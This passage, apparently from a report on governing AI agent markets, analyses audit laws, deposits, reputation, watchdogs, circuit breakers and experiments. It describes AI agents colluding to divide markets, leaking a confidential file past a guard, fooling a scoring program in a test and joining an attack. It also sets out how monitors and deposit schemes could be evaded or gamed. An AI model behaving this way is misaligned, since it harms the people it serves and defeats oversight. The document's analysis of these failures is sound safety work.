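Automatic monitors and logs depend on whoever runs the market, but a few governments have begun to require audits of AI developers. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Illinois law goes significantly further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year.

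The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above \$500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than \$1 billion of property, for example through a cyberattack that no person meaningfully supervised.

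The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements. It must have access to technical experts in the safety of such models, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

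The auditor then writes a report on any material departures from the rules, with recommendations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor can't order the developer to change anything or to delay a model. Only the state's Attorney General can go to court, and the penalty is at most \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, \$1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

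These rules remove some obvious ways to buy a good report, but the developer still chooses its auditor. A firm that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Illinois doesn't require auditors to have a state license or approval. Its main safeguards against a lax auditor are the published report, which must describe the audit's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature, and legal protection for employees who report violations.

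The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported that the attack on Hugging Face caused any of these. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scoring program during a test of hacking skills. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI would have had to report this.

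This law doesn't come close to covering the spoiled salmon. The exporter's agent and the haulier's may both run on models from audited developers, but the act doesn't require anyone to examine how the two agents deal with each other. The businesses that operate them are also much too small to fall under the act. Even if the same fraud happened to 100,000 lorry-loads and cost exporters \$200 million in haulage fees, it wouldn't be a single incident costing \$1 billion.

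An audited developer could cover agent markets in its own framework, for example by promising to test how large groups of its agents behave together. The auditor would then have to check that the developer kept the promise. But the developer writes the framework, so it could leave out such a promise and still pass the audit. For now, the operator of a market is best able to audit agents that belong to many owners, because it can make inspection a condition of entry. However, it can inspect only those who join, and it may not want to drive away customers with strict inspections.

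### Restraining the adjudicators

AgentCity gives this job to its human adjudicators, and it has several rules to restrain them:

- **Quorum:** there must be at least five adjudicators, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven.
- **Rotation:** no adjudicator may be the only person to approve more than two decisions of the same type in a row.
- **Conflicts of interest:** adjudicators can't rule on a job if they are linked to an agent that takes part in it.
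- **Removal:** two-thirds of the adjudicators can vote to take a colleague's deposit. In a group of seven, that means five votes.

If conflicts of interest or absences leave fewer than half of the adjudicators available, one senior adjudicator can act alone. This could happen without any wrongdoing, for example if agents linked to four of the seven adjudicators won work on the same job, leaving only three able to rule on it. The software marks each decision the senior adjudicator makes alone and requires an audit after the job.

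Ruan and Zhang then calculate what it would cost to bribe the adjudicators. Each of them deposits an equal share of the value of the job, so with seven adjudicators and a job worth \$100,000:

deposit per adjudicator = \$100,000 ÷ 7 ≈ \$14,286

cost of bribing five = 5 × \$14,286 ≈ \$71,429, or 5/7 ≈ 71% of the job's value

Five corrupt adjudicators could decide whatever they liked and couldn't be removed, since removal takes five votes and only two other adjudicators remain. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery is irrational unless the attacker stands to gain more than about 71% of the job's value. But when they calculate deposits for agents doing high-risk tasks, they assume that an attacker could capture the job's full value. On that assumption, an attacker who paid \$71,429 in bribes on a \$100,000 job would still profit by \$28,571.

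Adding adjudicators doesn't help much either. There are more people to bribe, but each has a smaller deposit, so bribing enough of them still costs between 67% and 80% of the job's value for every group size that Ruan and Zhang list. Adjudicators pay their deposits when they register, so one deposit might have to cover several jobs at once. If seven people judged ten \$100,000 jobs on the same deposits, \$71,429 in bribes could influence decisions about \$1 million of work.

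The calculation also assumes that a bribe has to match the deposit. An adjudicator who thinks only about money will accept less than that, because she loses the deposit only if someone catches her and her colleagues punish her:

lowest acceptable bribe = deposit × chance of being caught × share of the deposit lost

Ruan and Zhang apply this kind of discount to agents, assuming an 80.5% chance of detection and a penalty of 33% of the deposit. With the same figures, an adjudicator would accept a bribe of about \$3,800, and bribing five would cost roughly \$19,000, or 19% of the job's value. Even that may be too high, because once five adjudicators have taken bribes, their colleagues can't remove them. The chance of losing a deposit that way is then close to zero. If removal takes five votes, three corrupt adjudicators can block it, because the other four are one vote short.

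The rotation rule limits how often one person can approve something alone, which implies that one person sometimes can. An attacker who only wants to unfreeze a single task might therefore need to bribe just that person rather than five adjudicators.

The deposit isn't the only thing that deters bribery. An adjudicator may value her reputation or fear prosecution, and many people would refuse any sum. Anyone who is offered a bribe might also call the police, so approaching five adjudicators is riskier than approaching one. These deterrents probably protect AgentCity better than the deposits do, but nobody can calculate them as a percentage of the job's value, and the 71% figure is not a minimum price for corruption.

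### A watchdog for the judges

Because corrupt adjudicators could block their own removal, Ruan and Zhang add an automatic watchdog. It raises an alert if, within 30 days, an adjudicator approves more than 95% of requests, approves more than 20 in a row, or weakens more than three safety settings. Two alerts about the same person freeze the system, and only a unanimous vote of the unflagged adjudicators can lift the freeze. If they don't lift it within 72 hours, jobs already under way may finish their current task, but no new jobs can start.

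The watchdog would catch an adjudicator who approves everything without reading it, but it probably wouldn't catch one who sells a single decision. She could also avoid the limit on consecutive approvals by rejecting something harmless every twentieth time.

It may also flag honest adjudicators much more often than Ruan and Zhang expect. If an honest adjudicator approves 85% of requests, as they assume, and makes 200 decisions a month, she has about a 64% chance of approving more than 20 in a row at some point that month. They estimate a 3.9% chance of a false alert per month, but that is the chance that any particular 20 decisions are all approvals (0.85²⁰), and a run can start at many points in a month. They plan to adjust the thresholds after watching real adjudicators.

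Törnberg would instead let evaluators keep their authority only if their past judgements scored well. They would have to record their reasons, and an independent body would hear appeals. He warns that people may then avoid risks to protect their scores, and that established evaluators may accumulate power. It is also hard to score a judge when nobody knows the right answer. One solution is to plant test cases, such as a fake shipment with a falsified temperature log, and count how many each judge catches.

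### When checkers share their mistakes

Many of these safeguards assume that a second checker will catch what the first one misses. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to miss the same things. Suppose two programs each miss 10% of breaches, and a breach escapes only if both miss it. The correlation between their errors is 0 if a miss by one has no bearing on whether the other misses, and 1 if they always miss the same breaches. Then:

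both miss = p² + c × p × (1 − p), where p is the miss rate and c is the correlation

independent errors: 0.1² = 1%

correlation of 0.5: 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%

The second program now misses 55% of the breaches that the first one misses, so 55 out of 1,000 breaches escape both programs instead of 10.

Adding more programs of the same kind may not solve the problem. If the checkers act like a single program in half of all cases and independently in the other half, which is one way to get a correlation of 0.5, even ten of them would miss about 5% of breaches. A mediocre but independent checker can help more. An inspector who missed 55% of breaches, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the program's, would also bring the joint miss rate down to 5.5%.

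It also matters how a system combines the checkers' verdicts. AgentCity freezes a task only if both of its scoring programs find a problem, so that one faulty or hacked program can't stop honest work. A breach then escapes if either program misses it:

| Correlation between errors | Breaches missed if one warning is enough | Breaches missed if both must warn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
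| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If a freeze requires warnings from both checkers, the two together miss more breaches than one would alone, and they miss even more if they are independent. AgentCity gets fewer false alarms in return. That may be a reasonable trade when a freeze is expensive, but the second program doesn't add protection against breaches.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and Ruan and Zhang accept that it could approach 1 if the checkers all run on the same compromised model. A market operator could measure the correlation by planting breaches and counting how many of the same ones the checkers miss. If two checkers each miss 100 out of 1,000, their errors look independent when 10 of the missed breaches are the same, and the correlation is 0.5 when 55 are. This method covers only the kinds of breach that the operator thought of planting.

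Törnberg suggests several ways to keep checkers independent, though he hasn't tested them:

- Choose checkers that belong to different operators, and where possible use different model families. Different operators are less likely to share a motive to look away, and different models are less likely to share a blind spot.
- Record each checker's judgement before it sees what the others think. Otherwise one confident mistake can spread to all of them.
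- Keep a record of which model made each judgement, so that an investigator can look for shared errors later.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that joined the attack may have persuaded each other on the message board, or they may have made the same choice separately because many of them shared a model. If each agent had recorded its decision before reading the board, investigators could have told these two causes apart.

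Using different brands of model doesn't guarantee independence. Törnberg notes that apparently separate agents may share training data as well as models. The exporter's thermometer shares neither, since it doesn't use a language model. Where a simple instrument or exact calculation can settle the question, it is likely to be a better second check than another AI system.

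## Can prices, deposits and reputation keep agents in line?

An audit helps only if somebody acts on it, whereas in a market cheats can lose money or customers automatically. Suppose a museum offers up to \$100 for a Spanish translation of a leaflet, and dozens of agents from different firms want the job. The museum can't inspect them all. It needs a market in which careful agents earn more than careless ones, so that owners have a financial incentive to improve their agents.

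Tomašev and colleagues outline markets of this kind in *Virtual Agent Economies*, and *Distributional AGI Safety* adds a longer list of mechanisms. Each mechanism targets a particular harm:

| Mechanism | How it works | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry and exit | Agents get outside data through vetted gateways, and people approve payments, code and messages before they leave the market | A crash or a hijacked agent affecting the world outside |
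| Auctions | Agents bid for scarce things | Rooms or computing time going to whoever is quickest |
| Reputation | An agent's past performance determines what work it can get | Repeated cheating |
| Deposits | An agent loses money if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence | Cheating on high-stakes tasks |
| Charges | An agent pays for the costs it causes others | Damage to people outside the deal |
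| Safety certificates | Tested agents can charge more | Careless agents undercutting careful ones |
| Automatic halts | Software slows or stops trading when activity looks dangerous | One failure setting off many more |

Both papers offer proposals, not experiments. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends starting with prototypes for narrow uses that people can easily control.

### Gateways, auctions and charges

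In a market with gateways, a translation agent could consult an approved dictionary but not the open web, where an attacker might have planted instructions for it. A person would read the translated leaflet before it went to the printer. Tomašev and colleagues admit that every useful channel is also a possible way out, and that too many requests could overwhelm the people who check them. Gateways therefore work best where a lot of activity inside the market produces few results that need to leave it.

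Auctions can allocate scarce goods. In a scenario from *Virtual Agent Economies*, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. They bid in an agent currency, and the one that gives way receives compensation, which it can spend later on something its user wants more. If the room is worth 40 credits to Ana and 25 to Ben, Ana's agent could pay Ben's agent 30 credits to give up the room. Both users would be better off than if Ben's agent had booked it first. But Ben's agent might start requesting rooms that Ben doesn't want, to collect payments for giving them up. And if Ana has ten times as many credits as Ben, her agent can outbid his even when he needs the room more.

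Some transactions harm people who aren't part of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charging for this harm, much as governments tax pollution. In its example, an agent that adds near-duplicate text to a shared database makes everyone else's searches more expensive and less accurate. If one extra entry costs each of 10,000 users a hundredth of a cent, the total harm is \$1, but the agent that added it pays nothing. The market would charge a fee that rises with the similarity between the new text and existing entries. An agent would pay a lot to add text that is 95% redundant and little to add new, verifiable facts.

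Measuring the harm is the hard part. Tomašev and colleagues accept that duplicates are sometimes useful. Invented facts, meanwhile, would look highly original, so the market needs a way to check whether new text is true, which is much harder than comparing it with old text.

They also consider a tiny tax on every interaction. When messages are almost free, an agent can send a seller a million offers to wear it down or probe it for weaknesses. A tax of a hundredth of a cent per message would make that cost \$100, and an ordinary buyer would hardly notice. A one-cent tax would be more noticeable, because most of the x402 payments Chainalysis counted were worth ten cents or less.

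### Halting the market

Stock exchanges introduced automatic halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of 1987. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index within a day normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

The record of such halts is mixed. During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic mechanism in Chicago paused trading in a major share-index futures contract for five seconds. US regulators reported that the contract's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But some individual shares, which traded elsewhere, kept falling for several minutes, a few to one cent.

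In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended it. One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as prices approach the threshold, before a halt can stop them, and their sales trigger the halt. It is hard to say how much of the fall the breaker caused, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

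The circuit breaker in *Distributional AGI Safety* would use software to look for signs of trouble, such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. It could then raise fees or limit requests for the agents involved. In a serious case, it could pause all non-essential activity until the operators had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

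An agent market is harder to halt well than a stock exchange. An exchange can watch one index, but a burst of transactions between agents might be a dangerous cascade or just the start of ticket sales for a popular concert. An investor who can't trade for 15 minutes still owns the same shares, but a traveller may be stranded if the market stops an AI travel agent after it has cancelled one flight and before it has booked another. So operators would have to decide beforehand which activity is essential.

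The magnet effect might also appear among agents that know the threshold. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the details of monitoring so that agents can't exploit them. This would help, but honest owners would find it harder to know what might get their agents stopped.

### Bidding with a reputation

AgentCity has a precise rule for combining price and reputation. It scores each bid like this:

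score = 0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Reputation and skill match run from 0 to 1, and newcomers start with a reputation of 0.5. Suppose an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 offers to translate the museum's leaflet for \$80, and a newcomer offers to do it for \$50. Both have a skill match of 0.8:

established agent: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (1 − 80/100) = 0.432 + 0.08 = 0.512

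newcomer: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (1 − 50/100) = 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.44

The established agent wins, and the museum pays \$30 more for its better record. After each job, AgentCity combines the agent's old reputation with a score for its latest work. If, for illustration, the old reputation counts for 90%, a complete failure cuts the agent's reputation by 10%. After one failure, the established agent's score for the same bid is 0.469, which still wins. After a second failure, it is 0.430, and the newcomer gets the job.

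This punishment is mild. The established agent can win again by cutting its price from \$80 to \$77, so the two ruined leaflets have cost it \$3.

The rule also affects how much safety is worth to an owner. Checking every translation might force an agent to charge \$20 more, which would lower its score by 0.08. Its reputation would have to rise by about 0.17 to make up for that. This might happen if checkers catch other agents' mistakes. If they don't, or if the mistakes harm only outsiders, the careful agent loses work to careless ones. The safety certificates in *Distributional AGI Safety* are meant to prevent this, but they depend on buyers who will pay extra and issuers who actually test the agents.

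### Losing a bad record and buying a good one

An agent with a bad record can start again. In Ruan and Zhang's published outline of AgentCity's software, an agent with no work in progress may leave the market, and the software then returns its registration deposit and deletes its reputation. If the agent registers again, its reputation starts at 0.5, like any newcomer's. At the illustrative rate, an agent that begins at 0.9 falls below 0.5 after six failures in a row, and from then on its owner does better to have it leave and register again. Adjudicators can ban an agent's ledger address, but its owner can easily create another.

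One answer is to give newcomers a lower starting reputation, but this hurts honest newcomers. With a starting reputation of 0.1, the newcomer in the leaflet example would score at most 0.448, so it would lose to the established agent's original bid even if it worked for free.

Attaching the record to the owner would be better. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require every agent to have an identity tied to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents create. If a bad record followed the owner, the owner couldn't erase it by creating a new agent. The owner could still set up a new company or borrow someone's name, but that takes more effort than registering a new address.

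An owner could also sell an agent together with its good reputation, or build that reputation through fake jobs. At the illustrative rate, an agent that starts with a reputation of 0.5 needs only 16 perfect jobs to get above 0.9. AgentCity's updating formula gives a \$1 job as much weight as a \$10,000 one, so the agent's owner could supply all 16 as trivial tasks.

AgentCity might even pay for the fraud, because it adds up to 25% to the pay of agents with high reputations. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 receives about \$1,115 for a \$1,000 job, after fees of 3%, and the treasury covers the excess. An owner who posts a job and has their own agent do it therefore makes about \$115, minus running costs. Another agent might win the job, but the owner could make that less likely by asking for a combination of skills that few others have.

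Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for circular deals and for groups of supposedly independent agents that fix prices. This should catch an owner whose two agents trade back and forth. It will be less effective against a dozen owners who hire one another's agents for work that nobody needs.

### When does a deposit deter cheating?

A deposit puts a cheat's money at risk even if it doesn't care about its reputation. It deters cheating for profit if:

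chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

If cheating is detected half the time and the full deposit is then forfeited, a \$1,000 deposit means an expected loss of \$500. That deters an agent's owner from cheating for a gain of \$400, but not for \$1,000. This assumes the owner keeps the gain even when caught. If the market holds the payment until it has checked the work, an owner who is caught loses both the payment and the deposit. The same deposit then deters cheating for any gain below \$1,000.

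Ruan and Zhang apply the condition to a \$100,000 job in which one agent could steal everything. They assume an 80.5% chance of detection and forfeiture of 33% of the deposit:

0.805 × 0.33 × \$376,259 ≈ \$100,000

The agent would therefore have to deposit almost four times the value of the job, and Ruan and Zhang recommend three times as much again to allow for errors in the estimate. Taking the whole deposit after a breach would reduce the basic requirement to about \$124,000, but an honest agent would then lose much more if it were wrongly found guilty. They acknowledge that the deposits in their prototype deter breaches only when the gain is about ten cents or less.

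The 80.5% figure depends on a weak assumption. In the model, three agents perform the same task, and nobody detects the cheating if two of them collude. Ruan and Zhang assume that 90% of agents in an open market would be willing to collude, but that a registration deposit worth about \$2.50 reduces this to 12%. If the registration deposit deterred nobody, their formulas would put the chance of detection at about 2%, and the agent would need to deposit more than \$14 million.

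If the chance of detection is zero, no deposit is large enough to deter an attack. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this for attacks that none of their checks can detect, such as an agent wasting computing resources while producing the right output.

Theft is also hard to deter when the opportunity is rare and the gain is very large. Suppose the museum's bookkeeping agent can usually steal at most \$50, but once a year it handles a grant of \$200,000. If theft is detected 50% of the time and the agent then forfeits its whole deposit, a \$1,000 deposit is more than enough for an ordinary day but far too small for the day the grant arrives. A deposit above \$400,000 would deter theft that day too, but it would tie up the money all year. Reputation may give no warning, because the agent can behave perfectly until then.

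The museum would do better to pay the grant into an account the agent can't touch, or ask for a large deposit only for that task. AgentCity similarly sets deposits according to risk. If a single task in a \$100,000 job exposes only 7.5% of its value, the deposit falls to \$28,219. But the gain from cheating may have little to do with the value of the job. An agent translating a \$100 leaflet might come across the museum's list of donors, which a rival fundraiser would buy for \$5,000.

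Some owners can afford the loss. This doesn't matter much if they only want profit, because losing \$500 on average to gain \$400 is a bad deal for a rich owner too. But some owners may have other goals, and a large company might consider a few hundred thousand dollars a fair price for ruining a competitor's product launch. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner who accepts the cost can continue until someone detects the misconduct. AgentCity's adjudicators can then freeze all the owner's agents, which is a stronger response than taking another deposit.

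### Who can afford to take part?

Honest agents get their deposits back, so the cost to their owners is what the money could have earned elsewhere. Ruan and Zhang put this at about \$103 a day for a deposit of \$376,259 at an annual return of 10%, while running the AI model might cost less than \$1 per task. An owner who can't raise the deposit is shut out, and Ruan and Zhang accept that a few well-funded firms may end up with most of the high-risk work.

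AgentCity proposes that small owners pool their deposits and bear penalties in proportion to their contributions, but this weakens the deterrent. Suppose ten owners each contribute a tenth of the \$376,259. If one owner's agent then steals \$100,000, that owner's expected loss is only about \$10,000. The other nine bear the rest, so the pool would need its own inspectors or a rule that the culprit pays first. Insurance has a similar problem, though an insurer can charge more for agents with a poor record.

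Reputation can also concentrate a market, because agents with good records win more work, which improves their records. AgentCity limits this with a formula based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. The index is 1 when one producer does everything and 0.1 when ten producers have equal shares. Ruan and Zhang say their default limit stops any one producer from taking more than about 63% of tasks when there are at least 15 producers.

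That limit is already very loose. Under the paper's formula, it is closer to 66% with exactly 15 producers, and it never drops below 63%, however many join. Two producers could share almost 90% of a large market.

The formula also seems to count agents rather than owners. If an owner splits an 80% share equally among eight agents, the index counts eight producers with 10% each, and the market passes easily. The limit is supposed to stop owners from flooding the bidding with extra agents, but adding agents makes the limit easier to get around. Counting shares by owner would help, provided that the market knows who the owners are. Under a much tighter limit, the museum might have to use a worse translator once the best one had reached its quota.

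Rewarding good reputations is also expensive. In Ruan and Zhang's example of a mature economy, the treasury receives about \$51,000 a month and pays out about \$98,700, including \$97,000 in reputation premiums. The average agent has a reputation of 0.7, and the premium starts at 0.5, so the treasury pays extra for average work.

Halving the premium would cut spending to about \$50,200, just below income. But about \$31,000 of that income comes from forfeited deposits. If agents stopped forfeiting them, the treasury would again be short by just over \$30,000 a month. Ruan and Zhang also suggest higher fees or a cap on total premiums. Paying the premium only for better-than-average work would address the cause of the deficit more directly.

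### Customers who don't notice a bad deal

Competition disciplines agents only if somebody notices when they do badly. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the market in which agents traded for 69 employees with \$100 each, gives some reason to doubt that people will notice.

Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with each other in a chat channel without asking the employees for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Only one counted, and the employees later exchanged the goods from its 186 deals. Every agent in that version used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two of the other versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

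People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got \$2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid \$2.45 less, in a market where the median price was \$12. A broken folding bicycle sold between the same two people for \$65 when Opus represented the seller and \$38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after Anthropic accounted for the sellers' asking prices.

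The employees didn't seem to notice the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. The survey was too small to show whether they noticed a little or not at all.

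Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot with self-selected participants, in a market not designed to be especially competitive. Colleagues selling old belongings may not look hard for signs of a bad deal. A company that buys thousands of parts a month would probably compare prices more carefully, but a person selling one bicycle has no other sales to compare.

Deposits and reputation wouldn't have helped the person who got \$38 for the bicycle. The Haiku agent broke no rule, so it would have kept its deposit. It completed the sale, so in a market like AgentCity its reputation would probably have risen. The seller had no reason to switch agents without knowing that another could have got \$65.

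Anthropic found the difference only because it ran the same market several times. An independent tester could similarly give rival agents the same items to sell and publish the prices they got. People could then choose better agents, if they could afford them. Those who couldn't would keep getting worse deals, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the losses could add up quickly because agents can negotiate far more often than people.

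## Do enforced rules work better than written instructions?

Deposits, gateways and audits cost money to build and run. Writing the rules into each agent's instructions would be much cheaper, but it works only if the agent follows them. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether agents will.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a written ban did little to stop AI agents from dividing up a market, whereas automatic fines greatly reduced the problem. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026) reported nearly the opposite. Agents with a detailed written rule broke it in none of 384 episodes, while one automatic guard let 22 violations through. The rules in the two experiments were meant to stop very different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

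### How two firms divide a market

The January experiment uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to make and the price falls as total supply rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, can make products A and B. Firm 1 makes A for \$40 a unit and B for \$50, and the reverse is true for firm 2.

Suppose the price of each product is \$100 minus the number of units on sale, as in the paper's sample prompt. The firms can compete in both products, or each can keep to the one it makes more cheaply:

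| | Each firm makes | Price of each product | Profit per firm each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | About 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other | \$63 | \$722 |
| Divided market | 30 units of its cheaper product only | \$70 | \$900 |

"Competition" here means that neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. In a divided market, each firm is tempted to cheat. Firm 1 could sell 10 units of B and earn \$1,000 for one round. But firm 2 would notice and might start selling A, so over many rounds both firms earn more by leaving each other's product alone.

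The agents can arrive at this without an agreement. They can't talk to each other in the experiment, but each sees up to 30 rounds of past results and keeps notes on its plans. The experiment follows a 2024 one by Lin and colleagues, who found that the cheaper producer of each product took over that product's market in all ten runs they reported with unequal costs.

### A public rulebook with fines

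Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules and tried to maximise long-run profit. In the second, their prompt also contained a written ban on collusion, market division and holding back output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. The third added an institution that could fine them.

The institution is based on a governance graph, a public, machine-readable list of the states an agent can be in, what moves it between them, and the penalties and ways back. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". Each round works like this:

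1. The market publishes each firm's output, the prices and the market shares.
2. The Oracle, an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, looks for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually alike, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case.
3. The published rules determine which change of state the case calls for.
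4. The Controller, another program, checks that the graph allows this change, applies the penalty and adds it to a permanent log.
5. Before the next decision, each firm reads a notice with its own status, its competitor's status and advice on how to recover.

Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of \$200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a few rounds. A firm earns a credit for two rounds of good behaviour, which it can use to reduce its fine.

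This is a small separation of powers, since the Oracle can't punish anyone and the Controller can apply only the penalties in the graph. But the same people wrote both programs, and firms can't appeal to a human judge.

Fines, like deposits, deter collusion if the expected penalty at least matches the extra profit. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra \$178 a round. A 35% fine on \$900 is \$315, so the chance of a fine would have to be at least 56% to offset one round of extra profit. But if the Oracle takes five rounds to act, each firm has already gained \$889, and even a single 100% fine would barely cancel that out. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect at about round five on average, and the first step is only a warning. The institution therefore depends on fining firms again if they keep colluding.

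### What the fines achieved

The researchers rated each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The tier depends on how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product, compared with what competition would produce. A fully divided market, as in the example, is tier 4.

They tested three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs under each regime, so there were 90 runs per regime:

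| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | \$79,829 | \$76,711 | \$66,815 |

The institution lowered the average tier in all six pairings. If it had no effect, the average would move in the same direction in all six only about 3% of the time. The written ban was much less reliable. With two Grok-4 Fast agents, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini agents, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

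The fines reduced collusion without ending it. No run in any regime reached tier 0, and about a quarter of the runs with the institution still showed strong or severe collusion. The threat of a fine wasn't enough by itself. The Controller had to act in all but nine of the 90 runs, and in total it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times.

The tiers also don't measure what customers pay, only how the firms split the market. If each firm made 15 units of both products, the price would still be \$70 and each firm would earn \$750, which is more than under competition. Yet this would count as tier 0, though the Oracle might notice that the firms' outputs were suspiciously alike. Total profit fell by 16% under the institution, which suggests that the firms didn't simply switch to this kind of deal, but the fines account for part of that fall.

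A divided market also isn't necessarily a sign of collusion, since a firm may specialise because its costs are low. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) instead tests whether agents punish a firm that stops cooperating with the others, which is closer to what economists mean by collusion.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because no regime had the notices without them. The notices advised firms to make a more even mix of products and reported how many more good rounds they needed. The researchers also tried several versions of the institution and chose one before the main runs, but they describe no similar search for the best wording of the ban.

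### A confidential file and two specialists

In Abdullah X's experiment, the first from the POLIS research programme, an agent working for an organisation called Alpha has a task that involves a confidential file. It can give the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to a better one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only if somebody approves the transfer or an authorised process removes the sensitive content first.

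The agent earns 10 points for using Beta's specialist without permission and 9 for asking for approval first. Using the inside specialist earns 10 points in the first version and 8, 5 or 2 in the harder ones. The agent can take at most six actions, and the task ends when it hands the work to a specialist who can do it. The specialist never has to make a decision.

The main study used four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each went through 96 scenarios under each of six sets of rules, so every set had 384 episodes:

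| Rules | Violations | Tasks finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Short instruction | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed instruction with the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that relied on a changeable label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checked the authority record | 0 | 367 |

Without rules, the agents improperly sent the file to Beta in 20.8% of episodes when the inside specialist was worth only 2 points, but never when the specialist was worth just as much as Beta.

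The weaker guard read the file's label, which could change even when nobody had changed the original permission. The guard worked as designed but relied on bad information. All 22 failures occurred in the 96 episodes built to create this mismatch. Abdullah X put the weakness there deliberately, so the experiment measures how often models use it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the failures and Mistral Small 4 for the other four. In a smaller test with difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past this guard in 25% of episodes, so the problem isn't limited to the cheapest models.

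The better guard checked the authority record instead. Agents tried to break the rule in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. It then let them try something else, and they finished the task safely in 44 of those episodes but did not finish it in the other seven.

In the main study, agents given the detailed instruction never attempted a violation. That is impressive for a few sentences of text, but nothing would have stopped an agent that ignored them. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks in a separate study, agents with the detailed instruction broke the rule in 1.7% of episodes, while the guard with the authority record let no violations through. Even zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a company whose agents handled 1,000 confidential files a day could leak about ten of them.

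The experiment compares whole packages of rules, so it doesn't show whether text or software is better. The detailed instruction explained that ordinary edits don't lift a restriction. Agents facing the weaker guard had no such explanation, though they did know which label the guard checked. Abdullah X plans another experiment to separate the parts of each package.

### Why the two results differ

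It is much harder to tell whether a firm has divided a market than whether an agent has sent a file to Beta, because each firm in the example makes about 64% of the product it can produce more cheaply even under competition. The written ban prohibited specialising in some products while leaving others to the competitor, but it set no numerical limit on specialising. It also encouraged each firm to maximise its own profit.

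Agents also had less to lose by obeying in Abdullah X's experiment. An agent that wanted the better specialist could ask for approval and lose only one point out of ten, whereas two firms that gave up dividing a market between them would each lose \$178 out of \$900, or about 20%, in every round.

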